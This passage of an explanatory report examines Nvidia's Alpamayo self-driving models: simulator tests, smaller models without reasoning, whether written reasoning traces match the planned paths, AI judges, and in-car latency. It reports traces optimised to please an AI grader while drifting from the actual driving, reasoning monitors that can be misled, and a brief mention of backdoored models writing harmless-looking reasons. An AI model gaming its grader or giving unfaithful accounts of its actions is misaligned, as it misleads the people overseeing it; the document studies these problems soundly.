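SIMFORGE-AI also tested Alpamayo 1.5 with FlashDrive, a method that makes the model run faster. *FlashDrive* (2026), the paper that introduced the method, had found that the faster version made as much progress along its routes as the original in a test on 100 AlpaSim clips. In SIMFORGE-AI's 94 scenes, the faster version had the highest pass rate of the three systems, at 77.7%. But in another SIMFORGE-AI test, with 32 scenes, it had the lowest, at 62.5%, compared with 75% for each of the other two.

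SIMFORGE-AI ran each scene only once and concluded that the differences in the larger test were too small to rank the systems. The reversal shows how much results from only a few dozen scenes can depend on which scenes are chosen. This is also a concern for Nvidia's 75-scenario comparison, although its fractional numbers suggest that Nvidia averaged several runs.

Uber's self-driving researchers found that reasoning can also make driving worse. In *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), they ran Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in CARLA, a simulator with computer-generated streets. On an empty suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four trials, and its reasoning traces mentioned speed bumps and animals that did not exist. When the researchers replaced the traces with an instruction to accelerate, the car completed the route every time.

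CARLA's images look different from the real recordings Alpamayo learned from, so the model would probably report fewer nonexistent obstacles on a real road. Nguyen and colleagues also caution that the traces may have had an unusually strong influence because the images were unfamiliar. Still, if traces can improve a path, they can also worsen it when they are false, so the benefit of reasoning depends on how often the traces are correct, particularly in the rare situations for which Nvidia introduced them.

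### KE:SAI's model without reasoning

On 2 November 2026, KE:SAI published a driving model with 68 million parameters that scored higher in AlpaSim than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5. Alpamayo 1 is about 150 times as large. KE:SAI trained the model in less than a day on one computer with eight graphics processors (*Learning to Drive in a Day*, 2026).

The model does not write reasoning. It receives the current image from the front camera, another from one second earlier, and the car's speed. It can also receive target points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead on the planned route. A small network turns the images into a top-down representation of the road, and another generates the path by flow matching, which Alpamayo's action expert also uses.

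KE:SAI attributes much of the performance to preventing two shortcuts in training. The first is to copy the car's current speed. In most recordings the car's speed stays roughly the same, so a model can get a low error this way while mostly ignoring the road, but it then brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. The second is to steer straight for the target points, even when one of them lies off the road.

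The training therefore has three stages. The model first learns to recognise the road and other road users without knowing the speed or the target points. It then learns to drive with the speed as an input, and finally with the target points. In the last stage, the training program hides each of the three points 91% of the time, so about three quarters of the examples contain none (0.91³ ≈ 0.75).

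Nvidia's traces address a similar problem in another way, because most of them explain a moment just before the driver reacts. Better training of a model that produces only paths might therefore provide some of the benefit of reasoning in Nvidia's experiments with fewer resources. The published results do not show how much, because Nvidia did not compare its traces with KE:SAI's method.

KE:SAI's result shows that a model can drive well in AlpaSim without written reasoning, but not that reasoning is useless, because KE:SAI's model differs from Alpamayo in many other ways. For example, it can follow exact points on the route, while Alpamayo 1 has no navigation guidance and Alpamayo 1.5 receives it as text. Route information had a larger effect than reasoning in Nvidia's tests.

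The training data also differs. KE:SAI used about 1,800 hours of public recordings, while Nvidia used 80,000 hours of mostly private ones. But KE:SAI's data included about seven hours from AlpaSim's training scenes, so the simulator's images may have more closely resembled what the model was trained on.

A car can score well in AlpaSim by staying on the road, making progress and keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead. Few AlpaSim scenes require the kind of reasoning Nvidia's researchers had in mind, such as working out what to do at a dead traffic light. Alpamayo could do better in those situations and still have a lower average score.

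### Results from the AlpaSim challenge

Models without reasoning also did well in the AlpaSim challenge. Lao Siji, Gao and colleagues' adaptation of the driver-assistance system openpilot, took third place in the PAI-AV track. It has fewer than 400 million parameters and finished ahead of most entries built on large general-purpose models. The winner of the nuPlan track does not write reasons either.

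Competition results are mixed. Poutine, a model that writes reasons, won Waymo's 2025 driving competition. The ranking of driving models can also change completely from one test to another. Gao and colleagues compared several models in AlpaSim, a similar simulator called HUGSIM, and NAVSIM, an open-loop test. Higher scores are better in all three.

| Model | Can write reasoning | Trained on AlpaSim scenes | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | NAVSIM |
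|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Yes | No | 0.185 | 0.280 | 89.2 |
| DrivoR | No | No | 0.349 | 0.322 | 90.1 |
| WA-JEPA | No | No | 0.331 | 0.461 | 91.7 |
| KE:SAI's model | No | Yes | 0.774 | 0.457 | 88.6 |
| Lao Siji | No | Yes | 0.907 | 0.460 | 88.7 |

AutoVLA, the only reasoning model in the table, has the lowest score in both simulators but beats Lao Siji and KE:SAI's model in the open-loop test. It is a different model from Alpamayo, and its low AlpaSim score is probably due largely to the unfamiliar images. But the results suggest that an advantage in open-loop tests, where Nvidia's evidence for reasoning is strongest, may not hold when the model has to drive.

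Software outside the neural network can matter as much as the network itself. Lao Siji has a rule that limits the car's speed according to the estimated distance and speed of the vehicle ahead. When Gao and colleagues removed this rule and two minor ones, at-fault front collisions occurred in 76 of 433 scenes, up from 15. Without these rules, Lao Siji drove no better than KE:SAI's model. A high place in the challenge is therefore evidence for the complete system, and only indirect evidence for the type of model inside it.

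Lao Siji does worst on left turns, where nine of its ten front collisions over three training runs were with crossing or oncoming traffic. At stops and when setting off from a stop line, eight of its twelve front collisions were with crossing traffic. In most of its front collisions, the car was ahead of where the human driver had been at that moment, typically by two seconds. A model that correctly reasoned "wait for the car from the right" might avoid such collisions. In Nvidia's closed-loop test, however, reasoning did not clearly reduce close encounters.

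## Do the written reasons explain what the car does?

Alpamayo's reasoning traces only partly explain its driving. In tests by outside researchers, the traces responded to what was in the camera images, but the path often differed from what the trace described. When the researchers changed the meaning of a trace, the path moved much less on average than when they blanked the cameras.

Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* paper lists "human-readable decision rationales" and the possibility of safety checks during the drive among the benefits of reasoning in text. It also argues that the decisions in a reasoning trace should "directly condition or control" the car's path, so that the reasoning affects the path rather than only commenting on it.

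Take the trace "Slow down to yield to the pedestrian stepping into the road." It explains the car's path only if three things are true:

- A pedestrian really is stepping into the road.
- The path slows down.
- The decision in the trace helped to produce the path.

Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the driving. A model can have one without the other. For example, learning to write about pedestrians may make the backbone better at detecting them, even if the action expert doesn't use the finished sentence.

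### Better reasons, followed less often

Nvidia's experiment with rewards shows that the quality of the reasons and their match with the path do not always improve together. The researchers took a half-billion-parameter model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning and trained it further with different combinations of rewards. For each scene, they scored the most likely of six attempts.

| Training | Reasoning grade (0 to 5) | Agreement of trace and path | Path error (ADE) | Close encounters |
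|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| With reasoning reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| With reasoning and consistency rewards | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| With reasoning, consistency and safety rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

An agreement of 0.62 presumably means that 62% of the traces matched their paths.

When the researchers rewarded only the reasoning, its grade rose by 45%, but its agreement with the planned path fell to 53%. This can happen because the reward depends only on the text. Suppose the model misses some roadworks, writes "Keep speed because the road is clear" and drives straight on. The reason is wrong, but it matches the path. If training changes the reason to "Move right to avoid the barriers" and the path still goes straight on, the grade rises even though the reason no longer matches the path. *Alpamayo-R1* describes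 such explanations as "fluent but causally disconnected".

Adding the consistency reward raised agreement to 85% and cut the path error by 9% compared with fine-tuning alone. The reasoning grade stayed at 4.5, so the model did not improve the match by returning to poorer reasons. In one of Nvidia's examples, the fine-tuned model wrote that the car should stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but its path stopped halfway and never continued. After further training, the path included the whole manoeuvre.

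The driving did not become much safer when the model gave better reasons and followed them more often. Close encounters fell only from 6.9% to 6.2%. They fell to 3.7% when the researchers added a reward that directly penalised unsafe paths. The added reward only slightly reduced the quality of the reasons and their agreement with the car's driving.

The reasoning grades in the table come from the same kind of AI grader that supplied the reward in training. A model trained this way can learn to write reasons that the grader scores highly, even when those scores are mistaken. The rise from 3.1 to 4.5 may therefore overstate how much better a person would find the reasons.

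### AlpaJudge

A later Nvidia experiment suggests this concern is justified. 雷峰网's *英伟达博客发声*, a Chinese technology news article from November 2026, gives results for a model based on Alpamayo 2 Super. Training with a baseline reward raised the model's score from an AI judge by 13.4%, but human ratings rose by only 1.8%. When Nvidia used AlpaJudge, the judge from its reasoning challenge, as the reward, the score rose by 10.2% and human ratings by 11.4%.

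Nvidia presented AlpaJudge to developers together with Alpamayo 2 Edge and describes it as "human-calibrated". Developers can use it to evaluate traces, to select training examples and to supply rewards. It has two variants:

| | AlpaJudge-RB (reference-based) | AlpaJudge-RF (reference-free) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A question, a reference explanation and the model's trace | Images from the two front cameras, the car's manoeuvres before and after the moment, and the model's trace |
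| Task | Judge how well the trace matches the reference | Judge the trace against the images and manoeuvres |
| Needs an expert explanation | Yes | No |

The reference-based variant receives no images, so it cannot detect an error that appears in both the reference and the trace. The reference-free variant can compare a trace with the scene, but only with the part in front of the car, so it would miss a cyclist approaching from behind.

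The reference-free variant scores five things. Safety and the match between the trace and the car's manoeuvre make up 60% of the total. The other 40% covers whether the causes are visible in the images, whether any important ones are missing, and whether they logically lead to the action. A trace with the right manoeuvre and entirely invented causes could still get 60%. Scoring requires knowing what the car did next, so this variant is useful for training and later analysis but not for checking decisions on the road.

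The human ratings are encouraging but indirect evidence that AlpaJudge agrees with people. The judge's scores and the human ratings improved by similar amounts on average, but the two could still disagree about many individual traces.

*VeriFine* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026) describes how Nvidia's researchers calibrated a pair of judges of the same two types, which may be the basis of AlpaJudge. People first score a set of traces, and an AI agent repeatedly revises the judge's scoring instructions to bring the judge's scores closer to theirs. When the revisions stop helping, the agent shows people the disputed cases and explains the judge's scores. They can then correct the judge, clarify the instructions or change their own scores. The researchers train a smaller model to imitate the finished judge, because the large one is too slow and expensive to use in reinforcement learning.

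Letting people change their scores is sensible, since they also overlook things. But it makes agreement figures harder to interpret, because some of the agreement may come from people moving their scores closer to the judge's.

*VeriFine* provides a second example of the reasons improving while the driving did not. The researchers trained a driving model three times from the same base model, each time using a newer version of the reference-free judge. They measured the results with a separate reference-based judge.

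| Judge used for training | Reasoning score | Path error (minADE) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 | 1.049 m |
| First version | 67.3 | 1.106 m |
| Third version | 71.6 | 1.029 m |

With the first version, the reasoning score rose by 11%, but the path error also rose by 5%. With the third, the reasoning score was 18% higher than at the start and the path error was 2% lower.

### Checking the trace against the scene

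Manalu, Wazir and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, tested whether traces depend on the scene by changing the scene (*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, 2026). They looked for traces that gave a particular object, such as a stopped truck, as a cause. They then used image-editing software to erase the object, its shadow and its reflections from every frame, and ran the model again.

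Researchers edited images to erase 157 objects named in Alpamayo 1.5's traces and 164 named in Alpamayo-R1's. The traces generated from the edited images no longer treated the erased objects as present. This is good evidence that the models get the causes they give from the images and do not just repeat common phrases.

The researchers could only erase objects that were there, so the test could not measure how often the model invents a cause, as Alpamayo 1.5 did in Uber's CARLA tests. The test also did not measure how often a trace omits something important.

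A trace can also name a real object that had nothing to do with the decision. The training data may encourage this, because GPT-5 had access to what the driver did next when it wrote most of the labels. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) examined the effect of such information by having an AI model explain 100 driving scenes twice, once with the human driver's path and once without it. Two annotators compared the explanations and preferred those written without the path in 121 of 200 judgments, preferred those written with it in 48, and had no preference in 31.

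A writer who already knows that the car braked can pick any plausible reason for it. Nvidia allows GPT-5 to cite only causes from before the decision, but the scene may contain several such causes, so the rule does not prevent this.

### Checking the trace against the path

Outside tests found much less agreement between Alpamayo's traces and paths than the 85% in Nvidia's experiment. Manalu and colleagues selected the scenes in which the model wrote that it would move left or right, and checked whether the path ended on that side. It did in 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, which is no better than chance.

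These figures probably make the traces look worse than they are, because the end of a path depends heavily on the shape of the road. A car at 10 m/s travels 64 metres in 6.4 seconds, and on a slight right-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres it ends up about four metres to the right of its original heading. If it moves half a metre left on that bend to pass a parked van, the trace "Move left around the van" is correct, but the test counts it as a contradiction because the path still ends to the right.

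AutoVLA, another driving model, did much better on the same collection of driving events: its words matched its path in 66 of 74 scenes. It may have used "left" and "right" mainly for turns at junctions, where the end of the path is a good test of whether the two match. On a second dataset, its left and right paths typically ended seven metres apart.

One of Manalu and colleagues' examples avoids the problem with bends. Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would move right because of a stopped truck. After the researchers erased the truck, the model wrote that it would move left because of another vehicle. The path stayed almost the same, so it cannot have matched both explanations.

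Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*. They collected a thousand unusual scenarios, including accidents, roadworks and bad weather, and compared four steering and acceleration actions in each reasoning trace with the planned path. All four matched in only 16% of scenarios for Alpamayo 1.5 and 14% for Alpamayo 2.

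Requiring all four actions to match is a strict test. For Alpamayo 1.5, individual actions matched 61% of the time on average. If the four were independent, all would match about 14% of the time (0.61⁴), which is close to the measured result. Alpamayo's short traces may also suit this test poorly, since Nvidia's labels contain at most one speed decision and one steering decision. However, general-purpose models did better, with all four actions matching in 30% to 39% of scenarios.

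When a trace and a path disagree, either may be better. Wagner and colleagues used a simple vehicle model to turn the stated actions into paths, then compared their scores with those of the original paths. For eight of ten models, the paths based on the stated actions scored better on average. The two exceptions were Alpamayo 1.5 and 2, whose original paths were the best in the study. When the two scores differed, the path based on the stated actions scored better only 46% of the time for Alpamayo 1.5 and 38% for Alpamayo 2.

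This comparison puts the traces at a disadvantage, because a phrase like "slow down and steer left" is much less detailed than a path. Even when the conversion used the human driver's real actions, it scored only 5.9 out of 10. Still, the result suggests that forcing Alpamayo to follow its traces more closely would not automatically improve its driving.

### Why a match does not prove a cause

Even if every trace matched its path, the traces might not have influenced the paths. Nvidia's rule-based consistency check does not examine how the model produced the trace or the path.

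Because the action expert also has access to the images, a pedestrian can lead the backbone to write "yield" and separately lead the action expert to brake. The written reason could therefore match the car's action every time without causing it.

Foutter and colleagues make the same argument formally. In their strictest definition of faithfulness, replacing one step of the reasoning has to change the action accordingly, and the images can influence the action only through the reasoning. If someone replaces "keep to the lane" with "turn right", the path has to turn right. They prove that a model that meets this definition would always produce consistent traces, but a model can also produce consistent traces and still calculate its path some other way.

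They also compared two versions of Alpamayo, one with reinforcement learning and one without, on 200 samples. An annotator judged whether the traces fitted the scene. Reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the trace stayed about the same or got worse. Much of what the model learned about driving evidently did not require better traces.

A driving model that met the strict definition could be dangerous. If it wrote that the road was clear, it would have to drive on even if the images showed a pedestrian. Alpamayo's direct access to the images makes its traces less reliable as explanations, but it can also keep the car from acting on a false trace.

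As a compromise, Foutter and colleagues trained a critic called Pinocchio to check whether the scene description fits the images and whether each later step follows from the last. Using the critic as a reward raised their faithfulness score by 4% compared with a method that rewards only the match between the reasoning trace and the action. The score is still based on consistency, so it cannot rule out that the model makes up its reasons after choosing an action.

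### Editing the trace

Researchers can test whether a trace influences the path by changing the trace while keeping the images the same. Manalu and colleagues did this with 349 recorded driving events from Nvidia's open data, repeating the test with three random starts.

Even a harmless change of wording can shift a path slightly. The researchers therefore also had an AI model paraphrase each trace without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

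```
effect = distance(path with edited trace, original path)
         − distance(path with paraphrased trace, original path)
```

The distance is the average over all points of the path. For comparison, the last row of the table shows how much the path changed when the researchers blanked the camera images.

| Change | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model rewrites the decision, for example from left to right | 0.48 m | 0.64 m |
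| A fixed template negates the decision | 0.10 m | 0.60 m |
| A decision from another scene replaces the original | 0.07 m | 0.48 m |
| Meaningless characters replace the trace | 0.03 m | 0.10 m |
| The trace is missing | 0.22 m | 0.01 m |
| The camera images are blank | 3.24 m | 3.28 m |

The trace influences the path, at least in Alpamayo 1.5. All three changes to the trace's meaning clearly affected the path, with 14% to 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Alpamayo-R1 responded clearly to only one of them. The released version of Alpamayo-R1 had no reinforcement learning, so that training may have strengthened the connection between trace and path in Alpamayo 1.5. But Alpamayo 1.5 also has a newer backbone, which could be part of the reason.

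Manalu and colleagues call the connection weak. Blanking the cameras is a harsh comparison because it removes the model's information about where the road is, but the effect of editing the trace also looks small in absolute terms. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s would normally brake at 2 m/s² for a pedestrian, and the written decision is changed from braking to keeping its speed. If the model followed the edit completely, its path would end 39 metres further on. In the experiment, rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by an average of 2.1 metres more than paraphrasing it did.

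Some edits, such as changing "move left within the lane" to "move right within the lane", would shift the path only slightly even if the model followed them completely. The averages combine these edits with ones that should have made the car stop or go. They also measure only how far the path moved, not whether it moved in the direction given by the new trace.

Removing the trace from Alpamayo 1.5 had almost no more effect than paraphrasing the trace. Wagner and colleagues also found little effect when they hid the trace from the action expert. The driving score rose from 4.69 to 4.81 out of 10 for Alpamayo 1.5 and from 5.06 to 5.10 for Alpamayo 2. When they increased the randomness of the text until the traces were nonsense, the paths became only moderately worse.

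Nvidia's experiments left open whether reasoning helps during training or while the car is driving, and these results help answer that question. If Alpamayo plans equally well without access to the finished trace, most of the benefit probably comes from training. The tests were open-loop, though, so they might miss small differences that build up over a drive.

A false reasoning trace can still do harm, as it did when Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in Uber's CARLA tests. The car replanned its path repeatedly, so even a small effect from the trace, in the same direction each time, could determine whether the car started moving.

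### Traces as evidence after a crash

A trace could help a crash investigator who would otherwise have only camera recordings and billions of numerical parameters. Suppose a car running Alpamayo hits a pedestrian. If the last trace before the crash was "Slow down to yield to the pedestrian" and the path continued at full speed, the model had almost certainly detected the pedestrian. The investigator could then focus on why the path did not match the decision.

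Wagner and colleagues are fairly optimistic about this kind of use. They call traces "a more trustworthy audit surface than commonly assumed", because most of the models they tested described better actions than they took. They make an exception for Alpamayo, which they compare to cases where a language model's stated reasoning misrepresents how it reached its answer.

If the trace does not mention the pedestrian, it is much weaker evidence of what caused the crash. The model may have missed the pedestrian, or detected them and written about something else. Alpamayo's traces are supposed to include only the causes of the current decision, so leaving out other road users is normal. Alpamayo 2 Edge does not write a full trace in situations it treats as routine, which could include the seconds before a crash.

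The word "because" in a trace needs the most caution. If a trace gives a vehicle ahead as the reason the car braked, an investigator cannot conclude from the text that the vehicle caused the braking. To check, the investigator could run the model again with the vehicle erased from the images, as Manalu and colleagues did, and see whether the car still brakes. This would require the camera frames, the car's recent motion, the exact model version and the random numbers it started from, so a recorder that saved only the traces would not be enough.

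Regulators could look for patterns across many drives, such as how often a car writes that it will stop for a red light and then keeps going. *Lost in Fog* (2026) suggests that changes in the explanation can also be a warning sign. It tested Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 clips with eight kinds of artificial disturbance to the sensor data. The path moved by an average of 21.8 metres when the disturbance changed the explanation, compared with 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same.

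This correlation does not show that the explanation affects the path, because a severe disturbance can change both. A changed explanation could still be a useful warning sign, but detecting the change requires comparison with an explanation for the undisturbed images, and a car in real fog has no such images.

Comparing the trace with the path during the drive avoids that difficulty but has other problems. As *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) points out, a trace usually describes an action in relation to the scene, while the path is only a list of positions. To check "yield to the pedestrian", a monitor needs information about where the pedestrian is and who should go first. If that information comes from the same model, the monitor may repeat the model's mistake. *Drive the Thoughts* also cites research in which deliberately manipulated models acted on a hidden trigger while writing harmless-looking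 reasons.

Regulators would also have to be careful about rewarding companies for convincing explanations. In Nvidia's experiment, training raised the reasoning grade from 3.1 to 4.5 but made the car's actions less likely to match the written reasoning, so a regulator who read only the traces would have seen only the improvement.

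## Can a reasoning model run inside a car?

A small reasoning model can run inside a car. Alpamayo 2 Edge, which Nvidia released in November 2026, has about 2 billion parameters and plans a path in less than a fifth of a second on DRIVE AGX Thor, an Nvidia computer for cars. The larger Alpamayo models need several seconds on similar hardware. There is no reliable public evidence that any production car uses one of these models.

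### The time budget

Latency is the time a model takes to turn a set of camera images into a path. Until the new path is ready, the car follows the previous one, which is based on older images. If a pedestrian steps off the kerb, the car cannot react until the model has produced a path that accounts for the pedestrian. At 50 km/h, the car travels 1.4 metres for every 100 milliseconds (ms) of delay.

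*Alpamayo-R1* gives 100 ms as the typical limit for real-time driving and reports a latency of 99 ms for the model. Nvidia's researchers measured this on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a graphics card for workstations. They also timed a version without reasoning and one that generates its path token by token instead of by flow matching.

| Step | Path only | Trace, then path | Trace, then path as tokens |
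|---|---|---|---|
| Encode the images | 3.4 ms | 3.4 ms | 3.4 ms |
| Read the input | 16.5 ms | 16.5 ms | 16.5 ms |
| Write 40 tokens of reasoning | None | 70 ms | 70 ms |
| Generate the path | 8.75 ms | 8.75 ms | 222 ms |
| Total | 29 ms | 99 ms | 312 ms |
| Distance travelled at 50 km/h | 0.4 m | 1.4 m | 4.3 m |

The backbone processes the whole input in one pass but needs a separate pass for each token it generates, so generating a 40-token reasoning trace takes four times as long as processing the much longer input.

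Writing the trace adds about one metre to the distance the car travels before it reacts. This is worthwhile if reasoning makes the car brake half a second earlier for an unusual hazard, which would save seven metres. In an ordinary emergency, a model without reasoning might decide to brake just as reliably, so the extra metre would bring no benefit.

### The released models are slower

The 99 ms figure probably comes from a much smaller model than the one Nvidia released. In the paper's test, each reasoning token took 1.75 ms. *FlashDrive* reports 17.7 ms per token for Alpamayo 1.5 on the same type of card, or 11.2 ms with more efficient software. The complete plan took 717 ms, even though the reasoning trace had only about 16 tokens.

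Computers that fit in a vehicle are slower still. Developers can run Alpamayo 1 on Nvidia's Thor computer, and Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1-10B (Vision-Language-Action)* gives instructions, but speed is the obstacle. On Jetson Thor, the version for robots, Alpamayo 1.5 took 3.8 seconds to plan one path. A car at 50 km/h would travel 52 metres in that time.

*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* reports a similar result for Alpamayo 1 on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer. Generating one path took about four seconds, which the researchers call impractical for real-time use. They add that a slow reasoning model could still be useful for supervising a lighter model that does the driving.

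A car may need several candidate paths, and by default Alpamayo generates a separate trace for each. Generating six paths this way took 13.3 seconds on the DGX Spark. The researchers reduced this to 4.1 seconds by using one trace for all six paths and making path generation more efficient. Sharing the trace raised the path error only from 0.725 to 0.743 metres, and the car drove slightly further in AlpaSim before its first failure. The separate traces had evidently added little variety to the paths, which fits the other evidence that Alpamayo's traces only weakly influence its driving.

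### Making a large model faster

Storing the model's parameters at lower precision can save time. Alpamayo 1.5 normally uses 16 bits per parameter, and the chip has to fetch the backbone's 8.2 billion parameters, about 16 gigabytes, from memory for each token it writes. With 4 bits per parameter, it fetches only about 4 gigabytes, but the parameters have to be rounded because 4 bits can distinguish only 16 values.

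*FlashDrive* uses 4 bits for the backbone's parameters and 8 bits for its intermediate results. The action expert stays at 16 bits because its output is the most sensitive to rounding errors. Together with the other techniques in the paper, lower precision reduced latency on the workstation card from 176 to 151 ms.

Another technique, speculative decoding, generates the trace faster. A small draft model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all of them in a single pass. The system keeps the tokens before the first one that fails the check, and replaces that one with the large model's own token.

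If the draft model guesses "Slow down to yield to the cyclist" where the large model would have written "pedestrian", the large model accepts the first six words and corrects the seventh, and so produces seven words in one pass rather than seven passes. The result is still what the large model would have written, so a poor guess wastes time but does not put a false cause into the trace.

This works well for Alpamayo because its traces are short and formulaic. *FlashDrive*'s draft model predicts eight tokens at a time, and Alpamayo 1.5 accepts an average of 5.6 per pass. A typical trace therefore takes about three passes instead of 16, and the time to write it fell from 171 to 58 ms.

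*Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes the idea further by having the draft model concentrate on the car's past motion, while the unmodified Alpamayo model uses the current images to handle anything unexpected. The work is split this way because most of a trace follows from what the car was already doing, and only a few tokens depend on something new in the images. This cut the time for writing traces by about three quarters.

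*FlashDrive* also reduces the work of processing images. Alpamayo 1.5 receives four frames from each camera, and three of them were already in the input for the previous plan. The researchers reuse the stored keys and values for those three frames and process only the new one. At first, this raised the error of a single path by about 0.3 metres, because the stored values did not quite match the new situation. Retraining the action expert removed almost all of the added error.

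The table shows the effect of all the techniques together, including a shortcut that skips some of the flow-matching calculations.

| | Alpamayo 1.5 | With FlashDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Workstation card, one path | 717 ms | 151 ms |
| Jetson Thor, one path | 3,770 ms | 944 ms |
| Jetson Thor, six paths | 14,597 ms | 1,523 ms |
| Error of a single path | 1.71 m | 1.57 m |
| Error of the best of six paths | 0.77 m | 0.84 m |

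The researchers call the speed-up nearly lossless. That is fair for a single path, where the error fell by 8%, but the error of the best of six paths rose by 10%. Reasoning improved the same kind of measure by less than that in three of Nvidia's four comparisons. The six paths had probably become more alike, so a car that chooses among several candidates would have fewer distinct options.

Even the faster version takes almost a second on Jetson Thor, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 13 metres. Driving a car would require a smaller model.

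### Distilling a smaller model

Nvidia describes two ways to distil Alpamayo, the teacher, into a smaller student model. In output supervision, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's paths and traces. In feature supervision, it also learns to reproduce some of the numbers the teacher computes on the way to its answer.

The teacher's finished outputs leave out much of what it has learned. If the teacher outputs a path in which the car waits behind a double-parked van, the student cannot learn from that example that steering around the van would have been almost as good. The teacher's internal numbers may contain information about both options. Developers can also run the teacher several times and train the student on all the resulting paths.

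In *Outcome-Guided Distillation* (2026), researchers distilled a driving model with 78 billion parameters into one with 8 billion, plus a separate network with 1 billion that generates the path.

| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 78 billion | 9 billion |
| Time per token | 455 ms | 68 ms |
| Score based on human ratings | 7.64 | 7.24 |
| Path error (ADE) | 3.20 m | 3.23 m |

The student was nearly seven times as fast, and its path error was only 1% higher. But its human-based score fell by 5%, so it lost some driving quality that the average path error didn't reflect. It was still far too slow for a car on the two older workstation cards used in this test. At 68 ms per token, a trace of 16 tokens would take more than a second.

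A student model is most likely to fall short of its teacher in rare situations, because it has less capacity and trains mostly on common scenes. An average score would barely reflect this loss, even if those situations were the reason for using a large teacher.

A student model can also copy its teacher's mistakes, just as Alpamayo can copy mistakes in GPT-5's labels. Recordings of human drivers help correct the driving path but not the reasoning trace.

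### Alpamayo 2 Edge

Developers can start with Alpamayo 2 Edge, which Nvidia designed to run in the car, instead of distilling their own student model. Edge is also partly distilled, because Nvidia used the much larger Alpamayo 2 Super to write the Chain of Causation labels for Edge's training, according to 雷峰网.

The backbone has 2.45 billion parameters and the action expert 0.2 billion, so the whole model is about a thirteenth the size of Alpamayo 2 Super. It produces paths in the same format as the larger models.

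Its camera input goes back further than that of the earlier models. The two front cameras each provide five frames, taken 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.1 seconds ago and at the current moment. Four side and rear cameras each provide three frames, going back one second. That makes 22 images, only six more than Alpamayo 1 receives from its four cameras.

The front video now covers the two seconds that Nvidia's labelling method uses to identify causes, but it may still be too short to tell who arrived first at an all-way stop.

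Nvidia reports a latency of 160 to 190 ms from camera images to finished path on DRIVE AGX Thor. Developers achieve this with TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running trained networks efficiently, and a draft model called DFlash2. Deployment also reduces the model's numerical precision to 8 bits.

While the model produces one plan, a car at 50 km/h travels 2.2 to 2.6 metres. The model does not meet the 100 ms limit in Nvidia's research paper, although Nvidia describes it as designed for real-time operation. If the computer finishes each plan before starting the next, it produces five or six per second. That may be enough for a car with a separate, faster emergency braking system, but it leaves less margin than the paper's figure would.

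### When the model writes a trace

*Alpamayo-R1* listed "reasoning on demand" as future research, because the model wrote a trace for every plan. Alpamayo 2 Edge writes one only in some situations. In routine driving, the backbone produces a single marker for normal conditions, and the action expert then generates the path as usual. The model still processes all the images.

According to 雷峰网, the backbone learns from its training data when to produce the marker and when to write a full trace. Most traces in that data come from moments when the car's behaviour changes. Nvidia has not described a separate component that assesses risk and switches the reasoning on.

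With the paper's timings, replacing 40 tokens with one marker would reduce the total time from 99 to about 31 ms. On a long motorway drive, this would free a lot of computing power for other tasks. It would not shorten the delay when a pedestrian steps into the road, because the model is supposed to write a trace then. Engineers have to plan for the slowest case, and adaptive reasoning mainly improves the average.

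Another weakness of the method is that the model has to recognise that a situation is unusual before it starts to reason about it. If it mistakes a junction with a dead traffic light for one without signals, it may treat the scene as routine and never write the reasoning that could have exposed the error. A separate warning system could reduce this risk if it did not make the same mistakes as the model.

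### What the 48.9% gain measures

Nvidia says that training in AlpaGym improved Alpamayo 2 Edge's closed-loop driving by 48.9% over the best version of the same model without that training. The figure measures the benefit of one training stage and does not compare Alpamayo 2 Edge with Alpamayo 2 Super, human drivers or a model that never reasons.

After the training, the model drove an average of 15.15 km in AlpaSim between incidents, which are at-fault collisions and departures from the road. The test had 875 scenes, and the model drove each three times. If the 48.9% refers to this distance, the earlier version averaged about 10.2 km, and incidents per kilometre fell by about a third.

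The test probably included few incidents. If each drive lasted 20 seconds at an average of 36 km/h, the model covered 525 km and had about 35 incidents, compared with about 52 for the earlier version. A difference of 17 is encouraging, but chance could explain much of it. The three drives through each scene are also similar, so they provide less evidence than drives through three different scenes would.

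The model was trained and tested in the same simulator, AlpaSim, so part of the gain may come from adapting to that simulator's images and traffic. Nvidia may also have counted different incidents in this test and in the one that gave Alpamayo 2 Super an AlpaSim score of 1.50, so the small model's distance of 15.15 km doesn't show that it drives ten times as well.

### Production cars

In August 2026, Nvidia still described all its Alpamayo models as "cloud-side teacher models, not in-vehicle runtimes". Alpamayo 2 Edge is the first exception, and it was less than a month old at the beginning of December. Carmakers usually need far longer to test new driving software before selling it.

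The Mercedes-Benz CLA is the only production car that Nvidia has linked closely to Alpamayo. But Nvidia's statements at CES conflicted, so they are not good evidence that the CLA runs an Alpamayo model or a model distilled from one.

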